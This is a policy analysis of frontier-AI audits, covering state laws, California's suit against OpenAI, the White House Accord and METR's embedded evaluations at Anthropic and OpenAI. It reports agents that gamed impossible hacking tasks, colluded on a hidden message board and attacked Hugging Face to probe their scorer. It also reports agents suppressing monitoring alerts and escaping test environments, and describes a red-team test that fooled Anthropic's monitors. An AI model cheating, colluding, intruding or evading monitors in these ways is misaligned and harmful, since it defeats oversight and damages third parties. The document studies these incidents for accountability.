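Technology trade groups have opposed audit requirements in California as part of broader campaigns against its AI bills. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required third-party audits and created a state board to oversee frontier models. TechNet, a technology trade association, opposed a later bill, SB 53, when it included audits. The Senate's final analysis still listed TechNet as an opponent after legislators had removed the audit requirement, so audits were at most one of its objections. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, however, recorded TechNet's position in September 2025 as "oppose unless amended".

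The Chamber of Progress, another trade group, made the industry's fullest case against SB 53. One of its analysts argued that the bill punished missing paperwork instead of tangible harm and called it "a compliance minefield without clear standards" (Albergotti, 2025, *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*). OpenAI compared the bill to California's environmental review law, which critics blame for years of litigation over new housing.

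The complaint about unclear standards is stronger against the Illinois audit than against SB 53. A developer must hire an auditor who follows generally accepted standards, but the developer can't look those standards up and is the only party that can be fined if the auditor gets them wrong. This supports writing standards and holding auditors responsible for meeting them, but it does little to show that developers should go unaudited.

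The largest developers have been more willing than their trade groups to accept state rules. Anthropic supported SB 53, saying that the bill would formalise what it and other companies already did, and that without the bill companies might have an incentive to put growth ahead of safety. According to MultiState, OpenAI has endorsed the framework emerging from the three states as the basis for a national standard, despite its earlier warning. OpenAI calls this approach "reverse federalism". Davis Wright Tremaine writes in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three laws have effectively created a national standard, because developers will offer their models in all three states.

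Supporting these laws requires fairly little of a company that already publishes a safety framework. The company also benefits from having three matching laws instead of fifty different ones while Congress and the White House consider overriding state rules. Illinois has prepared for a federal law by letting the Agency designate a federal regime that developers may follow instead of the state's, but only if that regime requires independent audits at least as strict.

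### California sues OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face and other incidents in which the company lost control of AI agents during testing. It was the first lawsuit by a state over the attacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Bonta said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 known incidents.

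The suit makes two claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled people about how safely it tested its models and that it let agents enter other organisations' systems. The second is that unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. Both claims rest on general laws that could also apply to businesses outside AI, such as paint companies or landlords.

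Although the ban on "unlawful" practices can let the state rely on breaches of other statutes, neither claim is brought directly under SB 53. One possible reason is that the AI laws define incidents narrowly. In Illinois and New York, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. If California's definition is as similar as MultiState suggests, OpenAI may have had no duty to report many of the 80 incidents.

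The older laws have an advantage because they do not depend on whether a company has released a model. One of the two models in the July test was unreleased, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, and the European Commission may struggle to apply the AI Act to such a model. California can still argue that OpenAI's testing endangered the public.

The fines could be small. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by both named defendants, the total would be $400,000, less than half of SB 53's maximum for a single violation. The total could be far higher if the court counted each customer OpenAI misled as a separate violation. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and a judge to order changes to its testing, which would probably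 matter more to the company than the fines.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta has had difficulty getting information from OpenAI. He announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena around the end of the month, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The complaint says OpenAI responded with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). Bonta's office said it still didn't know the full scope of the problem and asked the public for information, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026).

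OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem, had published technical and independent reports, and would continue to work with Bonta's office. He also said the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a challenge that every major AI lab had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

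Bonta sued four months after the attack, which is quick for a case of this kind. But the complaint draws on OpenAI's own disclosures, including the figure of 80 incidents and the company's October report that agents had suppressed monitoring alerts. Lawyers at other developers may conclude that publishing less is safer. Reuters notes that AI companies have often disclosed such incidents weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

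In September, Bonta and a bipartisan group of other state attorneys general asked Congress to regulate large AI models and their developers, which suggests that they do not think lawsuits are enough. If Bonta wins this case, a judge may order OpenAI to test its models safely, and California would then need people who can tell whether it complies.

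## The White House Accord, under which companies choose their own auditors

On 29 September 2026, seven weeks before California sued OpenAI, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Among other things, the companies agreed to have outsiders check their safety controls. The Accord has no legal force, and each company chooses its own auditor. Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* described the agreement as a way to address public concern about AI without new government rules.

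### Four layers of control

The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but didn't sign, according to the Hindustan Times article *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The Accord fills a single page, most of which appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). It calls for four layers of "controls and audits":

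1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
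4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) links the accord's wording on hacking to incidents, previously disclosed by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, in which models got out of their test environments.

A weak safeguard can pass the audit, as it can under the Illinois law, because the audit checks whether safeguards are "operating as intended" and the company decides what it intends. For example, a filter meant to block only the most obvious requests for help with a pathogen works as intended even if a slightly reworded request gets through.

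### The deadlines and the auditors named so far

On 3 December officials met the six companies and announced deadlines, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet by then to review compliance with the Accord. The announcement gave no date for finishing an audit.

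The companies have to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so some may sign a contract before either side knows what the auditor will check. An auditor could help write the standards during that month, but it would then be judging its own work.

OpenAI seems to be the only signatory that has publicly named outside evaluators in connection with the Accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that it signed agreements with four evaluators in November. Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for doing well. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during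 training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, which sounds more like technical help than an audit.

This work fits the Accord's wording on monitoring and unintended hacking quite well, but as described, it doesn't cover controls on biological or chemical threats. OpenAI calls the work a first phase, so the company may hire someone else to cover those controls.

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture on 18 September, before the Accord existed. It is paying Accenture directly, although it thinks the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic may count Accenture as its auditor under the Accord. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX did not appear to have named an auditor by early December.

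### Terms left to each company

According to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*, the Accord includes no penalties, no federal agency to supervise compliance, no government certification, no technical standards for what an auditor must test and no definition of a qualified auditor. The law firm Crowell & Moring points out in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that California created a process in October for validating AI auditors, but the Accord doesn't require signatories to use a validated auditor.

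The Accord doesn't define "independent" either. Stock exchange rules define an independent director for listed companies, so the promise of an independent board committee has a fairly clear meaning, but no equivalent rule exists for AI auditors. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) notes that internal audit is standard at listed companies and financial firms, and that some of them outsource it. The Accord doesn't expressly stop a company from hiring one firm both to support its internal team and to audit that team.

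The Accord also leaves the scope of the audit open, so a company could ask for an assessment of one model, or of its cybersecurity controls alone, and still say it had worked with an outside auditor.

The auditor reports to the board committee. The Accord doesn't mention publishing the report or sending it to the government, so an official would see it only if the company chose to share it or an agency demanded it in an investigation. Illinois will at least receive a redacted copy of its audits.

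The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards and best practices, so the companies may write the standards that their own auditors apply. Crowell & Moring warn that these meetings could raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. The legal risk may make the companies' lawyers wary of agreeing on anything very specific.

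### Accountants, security assessors and research evaluators

Three kinds of firm could plausibly do these audits. Suppose Tarn, the invented developer, has a monitoring system that is meant to alert staff whenever an AI agent tries to leave its test environment. Each kind of firm would check it differently.

| Firm | What it might do | What it might report | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
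| Accounting firm | Follow 40 past alerts through Tarn's records | Staff handled 38 properly and never closed two | Escape attempts that set off no alert |
| Cybersecurity assessor | Inspect network settings, access rights and logs | One test server can reach the internet | A way out that nobody has thought of |
| Research evaluator | Stage 200 escape attempts using the model | The system flagged 150 of them | Whether managers and the board act on alerts |

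A faulty configuration reportedly let Claude reach real systems during tests last summer, so the security assessor's finding matters even though it may look mundane. An accounting firm would be well suited to checking the internal team and the board committee, because that work is mostly finding out who knew about a problem and what they did. Only the research evaluator would discover that the monitoring system misses a quarter of the attempts.

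Even that figure might not hold outside the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR it was very difficult to make results informative beyond the specific settings tested. He still thinks evaluations have produced strong evidence on some important questions, such as whether current models cheat on tasks to pursue some long-term goal. He thinks they don't cheat for that reason.

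A good audit of a frontier developer would probably need all three kinds of skill. Under the Accord, a company can hire an "auditor or evaluator", so it can choose the kind least likely to find its particular weakness. Some organisations are trying to combine the skills. The American accountants' professional body and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents, now jointly offer a standard examination of a company's security and privacy controls together with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents.

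Large consulting firms can also hire for all three, but they tend to have more business with their clients. Accenture has a separate arrangement with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies, and NPR found that the companies did not address the possible conflict of interest in their press releases.

Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, put the number of research evaluators at a few dozen organisations worldwide. Although this scarcity should in theory help evaluators negotiate, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power", because no law makes them hire anyone or sets how extensive the work should be. A December deadline for hiring an auditor may help evaluators a little, but a company that dislikes one evaluator's terms can still hire an accounting firm.

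### A task force with no announced technical staff

On 4 October, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, which he said followed from the Accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Emil Michael of the Defense Department and Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office. Its members include the vice president and several cabinet officials, according to Infostart's *Donald Trump megint lépett egy váratlant MI-ügyben* (2026), and its outside advisers are David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice.

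These people have plenty of political authority, but none of them is known for testing AI models. Clayton is a lawyer who used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. The administration has not announced any technical staff for the task force, but the task force could borrow some from CAISI. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, lead a working group on carrying out the Accord, and senior CAISI staff were due to report to Cairncross and one other official after moving to the White House. Those staff could probably tell a thorough audit from a careless one if a company showed them the report.

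It is unclear whether anyone on the task force will ask to see an audit. In early October, El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* found nothing that gave the group a role in enforcing the pledge. By mid-October, Clayton was describing "a protocol and a path" for ensuring that companies implemented the pledge, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Michael is developing ways for companies to warn the government about hacks, jailbreaks and other problems, but these may not cover audit findings.

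The task force also has little time. The White House established it for 120 days at its first meeting on 15 October. Unless Trump extends it, it will expire around 12 February, less than two weeks after the Accord's last deadline. Few audits are likely to be finished by then.

Clayton has compared the task force's work to finance, where the SEC and the Federal Reserve worked out risk models with the industry. Those agencies had permanent staff and legal powers over the firms involved, but the task force has no such powers over AI companies.

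Some of the administration's leading figures also distrust the evaluators who know most about frontier models. Sacks, who leads the task force's study of AI risks, has called outside assessments "pseudoscience" and questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The FTC, under Ferguson, has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, according to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*. A company that wants to please the administration might reasonably see an accounting firm as the safer choice, although OpenAI hired METR as one of its assessors about six weeks after news of the investigation.

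### Who checks the auditors?

Avani Desai, who runs the cybersecurity assessment firm Schellman, argued in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour, and that customers and regulators wouldn't know how much to trust either. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent review of the assessors' work.

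Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest, which she discloses in her article. If customers came to expect accreditation, Schellman would gain, and a nonprofit such as METR might have to become accredited or find an accredited partner. But people who don't sell such services have raised the same problem. In September, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter asking that evaluators have no other significant business with the developers they assess, a condition Accenture would probably not meet.

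Her criticism is right about the Accord. Only the board committee has a clear duty to read the auditor's report, and its members may not know what a careful evaluation looks like, so they could miss careless work. As in Illinois, no public body oversees the auditor.

The argument for the Accord is that voluntary audits can begin now. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Illinois won't require audits until 2028, Trump has ruled out federal regulation, and Congress is at an impasse. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters that the Accord was "a start". According to National Law Review, developers know things about their systems that regulators may not. Auditors who start in January could find out how long the work takes and what access it needs, which could help legislators write a better law.

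This is a good reason to start without waiting for Congress, but legislators can learn from the first audits only if they can read them. OpenAI has said that reports from its assessors will follow. If the other companies share theirs only with their boards, outsiders will learn very little from the early audits. It can also take years for voluntary commitments to become law. President Biden obtained safety commitments from a similar group of companies in 2023, and three years later Congress was still considering a bill with comparable requirements.

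### Could anyone enforce a broken promise?

Trump called the Accord "morally binding". A company that breaks it might still face legal action under existing laws against deception. Clayton has said the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with wrongdoing, and Zweifel-Keegan thinks the FTC can enforce commitments like these.

Mondaq's *The FTC's Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026) explains that the FTC treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and is material to the consumer's decision. If Tarn told customers that an independent auditor had found its safety controls effective, when the auditor had looked at only one of them, that would probably be deceptive, since a business choosing an AI supplier might well rely on the claim. Deception would also be fairly easy to show if a signatory had hired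 no auditor at all, because the Accord states that the companies "are committed to doing this".

A weak audit would be much harder to challenge, because most of the Accord describes what companies "should" do and it sets no standard for an adequate audit. A company that hired a lenient firm for a narrow job could say it had done everything it promised.

The FTC may also be reluctant to act. Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* reports that the agency now brings fewer cases over what AI products can do but still pursues false claims about them. Ferguson long opposed acting against AI companies before anyone had shown harm, though since the attack on Hugging Face he has stressed that existing law applies to AI agents. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It has to obtain an order and can then seek fines if the company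 violates it. State attorneys general can enforce their own states' consumer laws, and California is already using one against OpenAI.

Securities law could matter more for companies that sell shares to the public. Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia are listed, and Anthropic has filed a prospectus. If a prospectus contained an important false statement about safety audits, investors who bought the shares could sue, generally without proving that the company meant to mislead them. Courts tend to dismiss claims based on vague statements, such as a commitment to responsible development. In 2025 an advisory committee recommended that the SEC require companies to disclose how their boards oversee AI. Such a rule would require listed signatories to describe the board committees they have promised, and investors could sue if the description were false. Without such a rule, a signatory that hires an auditor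 and says nothing about the results runs little legal risk under either kind of law.

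## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside evaluators had worked inside two of the Accord's signatories, Anthropic and OpenAI, before the Accord existed. During 2026 METR, a nonprofit, examined both companies' internal systems and records several times, often in their offices. It found flaws that would have been very hard to spot from outside. Both companies gave METR far more access than any law required, but they decided when it could come, what it could examine and, to a large extent, what it could publish.

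Charnock and colleagues call this kind of work an embedded assessment, in which evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually on its premises. Inspectors in older industries routinely work this way. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two inspectors at each nuclear plant, and American slaughterhouses can't process animals for human food unless a federal inspector is present. Those inspectors have a legal right to be there, but METR can do this work only if the developer invites it.

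| METR's work in 2026 | People and time | Access | Developer's control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of Anthropic's agent monitoring, March | One person, three weeks | Monitoring and security systems, staff | Unclear; only Anthropic received the full report |
| Investigation at OpenAI, July and August | Three people, six days | Agent transcripts, message data, nine researchers | Could redact anything non-public except the scope and terms |
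| Review of Anthropic's case on misalignment, October | Three authors | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could redact or veto; did neither |
| Assessment of Anthropic's research speed, November | A METR team, about 11 weeks | Training metrics, scores of unreleased models, staff interviews | Could redact non-public information, and did so heavily |

### A three-week test at Anthropic

Developers use AI agents to write code and run experiments, and use other AI models to monitor the agents. In March METR (2026) sent a staff member, David Rein, to attack part of Anthropic's monitoring system. Anthropic gave him access to the systems he needed, and its staff answered his questions.

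Rein found several flaws that Anthropic had not known about. Some agent activity escaped monitoring, and he could reliably fool the monitors. He suspected that the system contained at least five to twenty basic flaws that agents could exploit if they had the right information. He still expected it to catch some, but not all, attacks by a badly misaligned model (one pursuing aims its developer did not intend), probably within days or weeks. Anthropic fixed one of the flaws in less than a day. METR concluded that none of the flaws severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's earlier report on the risk of sabotage.

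Much of Rein's confidence came from how little the agents knew. He gave Anthropic's models 32 ideas for getting around the company's controls, half of them good, and asked which were good. The best model was right 59 percent of the time, not much better than guessing, while a human researcher got about 90 percent on a sample of 12. Rein expected that a misaligned model could get away with serious attacks if it knew the whole system. Models have improved a lot since March, so his results may be out of date.

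He was also one person testing part of one company's defences. Charnock and colleagues point out that METR's account does not cover whether Anthropic's staff act on the monitors' alerts, or what would have happened if Anthropic had refused to fix a flaw. Few people could check his work, because his 26-page report went only to Anthropic and, in redacted form, to some of METR's staff.

More of the findings came out in May in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The four companies let METR publish it without their approval, but the report leaves out some supporting context and does not mark each omission.

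### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI invited METR in because OpenAI's agents had attacked another company. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on 8 July to attempt a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the targets can't be broken into this way.

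OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation. Some of those with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for one another on an internal system. About 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers, but wrongly believed that OpenAI's automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scorer worked.

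On 29 July OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions for an outside investigation. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. For the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR noted in a draft that the data were incomplete, OpenAI supplied a second, overlapping set of nearly 1,200, which it selected with a simple search for agents that had used the message board.

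To test whether this larger set was complete, the team took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. It estimated that the agents in its data accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. The extra data led METR to expand and revise its report considerably. OpenAI deserves credit for providing it, but METR could not have insisted on more if OpenAI had stopped after the first visit.

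The team still could not query the unreleased research model that about 95 percent of the attacking agents ran on. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The team also had to ask OpenAI for data from its infrastructure instead of extracting the data itself.

The agreed scope left out several things the public might want to know, including whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion went and whether the planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, although agents compromised more of its systems after that. METR had published its view of what such investigations should cover a day before the agreement. It wanted investigators to trace misbehaviour back to a model's training and to judge the planned fixes, which The Decoder reported could take weeks or months.

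The three-person team had six days to examine more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words long. They could not read them all, so they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5 percent of the attackers. The model made mistakes, and its summaries tended to adopt the attackers' point of view. The team saw no sign that it had lied but could not rule that out. A regulator with full legal powers would have the same problem when investigating an incident this large.

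OpenAI could redact almost any non-public information. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the published version, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed details of how it had trained and used the research model. METR wrote that, except where it noted otherwise, the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions.

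Dependence on developers can affect an honest evaluator. In a footnote to METR's report, the investigators wrote that they were aware while working that they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. This influenced some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. Few auditors would admit this, and METR's openness is a reason to trust it. But readers can't tell which sentences would have been harsher if METR had not needed developers to invite it back.

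METR was invited back to OpenAI. According to METR's *Updates* page, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research reported in October that they had tested OpenAI's internal monitoring for three weeks and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI, which had earlier allowed an investigation after an incident, was now allowing a test that might prevent one.

Preparing for an outside review can itself turn up problems. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests and reported three break-ins by Claude. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search had missed some transcripts, which staff noticed only while assembling material for METR. The missed transcripts contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing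 else as serious.

### Reviews of Anthropic's risk report

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's written arguments that its models pose little catastrophic risk. In May, it published its review of the February report's argument on automated research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, made a new case, and METR reviewed two parts of it.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of the report, and called the review relatively lightweight. They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker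 than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic could have vetoed this review but let METR publish it without redactions. METR made minor edits in response to the company's comments but did not change its conclusions. This is fairly good evidence that Anthropic tolerates criticism, though a right of veto can make an evaluator cautious even if the developer never uses it.

METR had much deeper access for its November assessment, which was also more heavily redacted. From 12 August to 29 October, its staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Faster progress leaves less time to notice a dangerous ability and respond to it. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Scores on Anthropic's own index of benchmark results had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent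 interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR could publish its overall conclusions, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR had found most informative. The same blogger, thezvi, noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the missing material included an analysis of what might slow progress down, which readers would need to judge whether the acceleration will continue. METR acknowledged in its redaction statement, republished in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that much of the hidden evidence was open to several interpretations. It added a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that the public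 would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

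The argument about a roadmap is a good reason not to publish the evidence, but a much weaker reason to withhold it from a public authority. The authority could check METR's reasoning in secret if it employed the necessary specialists.

On the same day, METR published a shorter assessment of the risk itself, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review therefore described the situation almost four months before it was published, and METR's other report had just concluded that progress was accelerating.

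### How evaluators depend on developers

In all these cases, evaluators got access through private agreements. Brundage and colleagues observed in January that developers usually grant access to non-public information through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Charnock and colleagues add that a developer may be more willing to arrange a one-off review when it expects a good result. The investigation at OpenAI is a counterexample because it followed a public embarrassment, though an embarrassed company may also want an outsider to confirm its account. OpenAI also chose which part of the events METR could examine.

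Confidentiality makes it hard to check evaluators as well as developers. If most of an evaluator's colleagues can't read its full findings, they can't spot its mistakes, and a rival evaluator is even less likely to. To address this, METR negotiates the right to disclose that a developer has redacted something and whether METR's findings depend on the missing material. This is much better than silent editing, but readers still have to take METR's word for how much the omission matters.

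Money is a smaller problem for METR than for most evaluators. In August it announced commitments of about $71 million, raised in six months. Free computing is harder to replace. The team at OpenAI used roughly $400,000 of credits in six days, or about $67,000 a day. At that rate, CAISI's entire annual appropriation of $10 million would last about 150 days.

Even an evaluator that paid full price would have needed two concessions from OpenAI. The company raised the team's limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens (pieces of text) a minute, and switched off safety filters that had been interfering with the team's analysis of hacking.

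People also move between evaluation organizations and developers, or hope to. An evaluator who might want a job at Anthropic has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, and someone who used to work there may find its assumptions natural. David Sacks has raised this kind of objection to METR.

Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving between evaluators and developers in either direction. American law already imposes a one-year ban on some senior bank examiners doing paid work for a bank they have examined. Charnock and colleagues think it would be impractical to exclude everyone with past connections to developers, because so few people have the skills, and put more weight on disclosure. They would also rotate evaluators, or have colleagues who don't work on site review the findings, since people who share an office for months tend to become friendly.

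Evaluators face legal risks too. Evaluators who attack a company's live systems need to know that the company won't sue, so Charnock and colleagues suggest a contractual safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action over good-faith work within the agreed scope. This promise would bind only the developer, so it would not protect METR from the Federal Trade Commission, which is already investigating it. Evaluators also need to keep any legal right to report wrongdoing, which a broad confidentiality agreement might discourage them from using.

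### The developers' reasons

Developers have legitimate reasons for some of these limits. An evaluator in the office may overhear a conversation about an unrelated project or learn how engineers solve a difficult problem, and either would be valuable to a competitor. Evaluators can also have security problems. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

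Security concerns partly support embedding evaluators. If evaluators work on the developer's laptops inside its building, the developer doesn't have to send sensitive material over the internet to an organisation with weaker defences. Charnock and colleagues also propose logging evaluators' activity, supervising them and restricting what they take away. Experts in American patent lawsuits work under similar rules: they read the other side's source code on a secured computer and take no copies away. With a long enough cooling-off period, an evaluator might pose less risk to trade secrets than an employee who can leave directly for a rival.

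Restrictions on notes and copies can leave an auditor with little to support its opinion, as the Illinois audit law shows. Charnock and colleagues mention leaving notes in escrow, where someone else holds them under agreed conditions. This might let a second reviewer check the work later without the evaluator taking confidential information away, provided that the developer doesn't control who can read the notes.

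Liability is harder to deal with. A written finding that a safeguard failed may become evidence against the company. A court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and California's suit against OpenAI draws heavily on the company's own disclosures. If assessments stay voluntary, only the companies that allow them take on this risk.

Developers and evaluators can agree in advance on how to correct factual errors and how to respond if a court demands documents. Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause that would let a developer block the findings as long as the public learned that a review took place. This might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would suppress the reports that matter most. Charnock and colleagues sensibly conclude that developers will largely have to accept the legal risk, because the work is meant to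 find problems.

Embedded work also takes up staff time on both sides. The burden is probably heavier for evaluators, who have few staff and must pull them from pre-release testing.

### Promises of permanent access

After the investigation at OpenAI, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He promised them ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's internal risk teams. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised employee-like access too. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support.

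Under Amodei's proposal, a developer could redact material that was security-sensitive, commercially sensitive, legally privileged, or confidential to someone else, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. This is a clear improvement on a veto, but it might not have changed the November report much, because McCandlish defended its redactions partly on commercial grounds.

The AI Evaluator Forum has endorsed embedded assessments and set some minimum conditions for them. Charnock and colleagues cite the Forum in arguing that evaluators should have full editorial control, disclose and manage their conflicts of interest, and avoid significant commercial ties to the developer and payments that depend on the results. METR's summer work met the last of these conditions. METR did not have full editorial control, because OpenAI could remove evidence, though it could not rewrite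 the conclusions.

Charnock and colleagues divide the design of an embedded assessment into seven choices. The investigation at OpenAI, which METR called an excellent precedent, falls well short of what Charnock and colleagues recommend.

| Design choice | Options | Recommended starting point | METR at OpenAI, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to examine | Agent monitoring, agents' permissions and security controls, model alignment | At least all three | Agents' behaviour in one incident |
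| Sources of evidence | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with the access of comparable employees | Transcripts, message data and interviews; no direct access to infrastructure data |
| Duration | Fixed, flexible, continuous | Continuous | Six days |
| Timing | One-off, periodic, after set events, unannounced | Continuous, with extra investigations after serious incidents | One-off, after an incident |
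| Terms | Access, security, independence, legal protection | Agreed in advance on all four | Questions and publication terms agreed at the start |
| Publication | Nothing, a notice, a summary, a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter, with narrow redactions | One detailed report, with broad redaction rights |
| Escalation | None, a senior employee, the board, government | A named senior employee, then the board | Unclear |

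Continuous access is the most important difference, because a developer's internal systems change constantly and a finding may soon be out of date. It would also let evaluators check that the developer had fixed the flaws they reported. The main objection is that continuous access requires far more people than METR has sent so far. Charnock and colleagues accept periodic reviews as a temporary substitute where evaluators are too scarce.

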